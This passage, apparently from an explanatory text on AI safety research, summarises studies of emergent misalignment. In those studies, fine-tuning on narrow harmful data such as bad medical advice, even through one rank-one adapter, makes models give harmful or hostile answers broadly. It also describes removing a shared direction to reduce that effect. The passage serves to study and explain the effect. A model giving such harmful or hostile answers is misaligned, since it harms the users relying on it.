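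A very small update can also change a model's behavior far beyond the topics in its training data. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause this in a model with 14 billion weights. Such an adapter has fewer than 20,000 trainable numbers when applied to one of the model's feed-forward matrices.

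A rank-one adapter can have such a broad effect because it adds the same vector b, scaled by a·x, to the residual stream for every input. Training on medical questions determines b, but a·x can also be large for other inputs, and later layers then respond to b. A follow-up study led by Anna Soligo tested whether different misaligned models share such a direction. The researchers removed a direction found in one model from the activations of others, which had been trained on different data and with larger adapters. This greatly reduced their misaligned answers.
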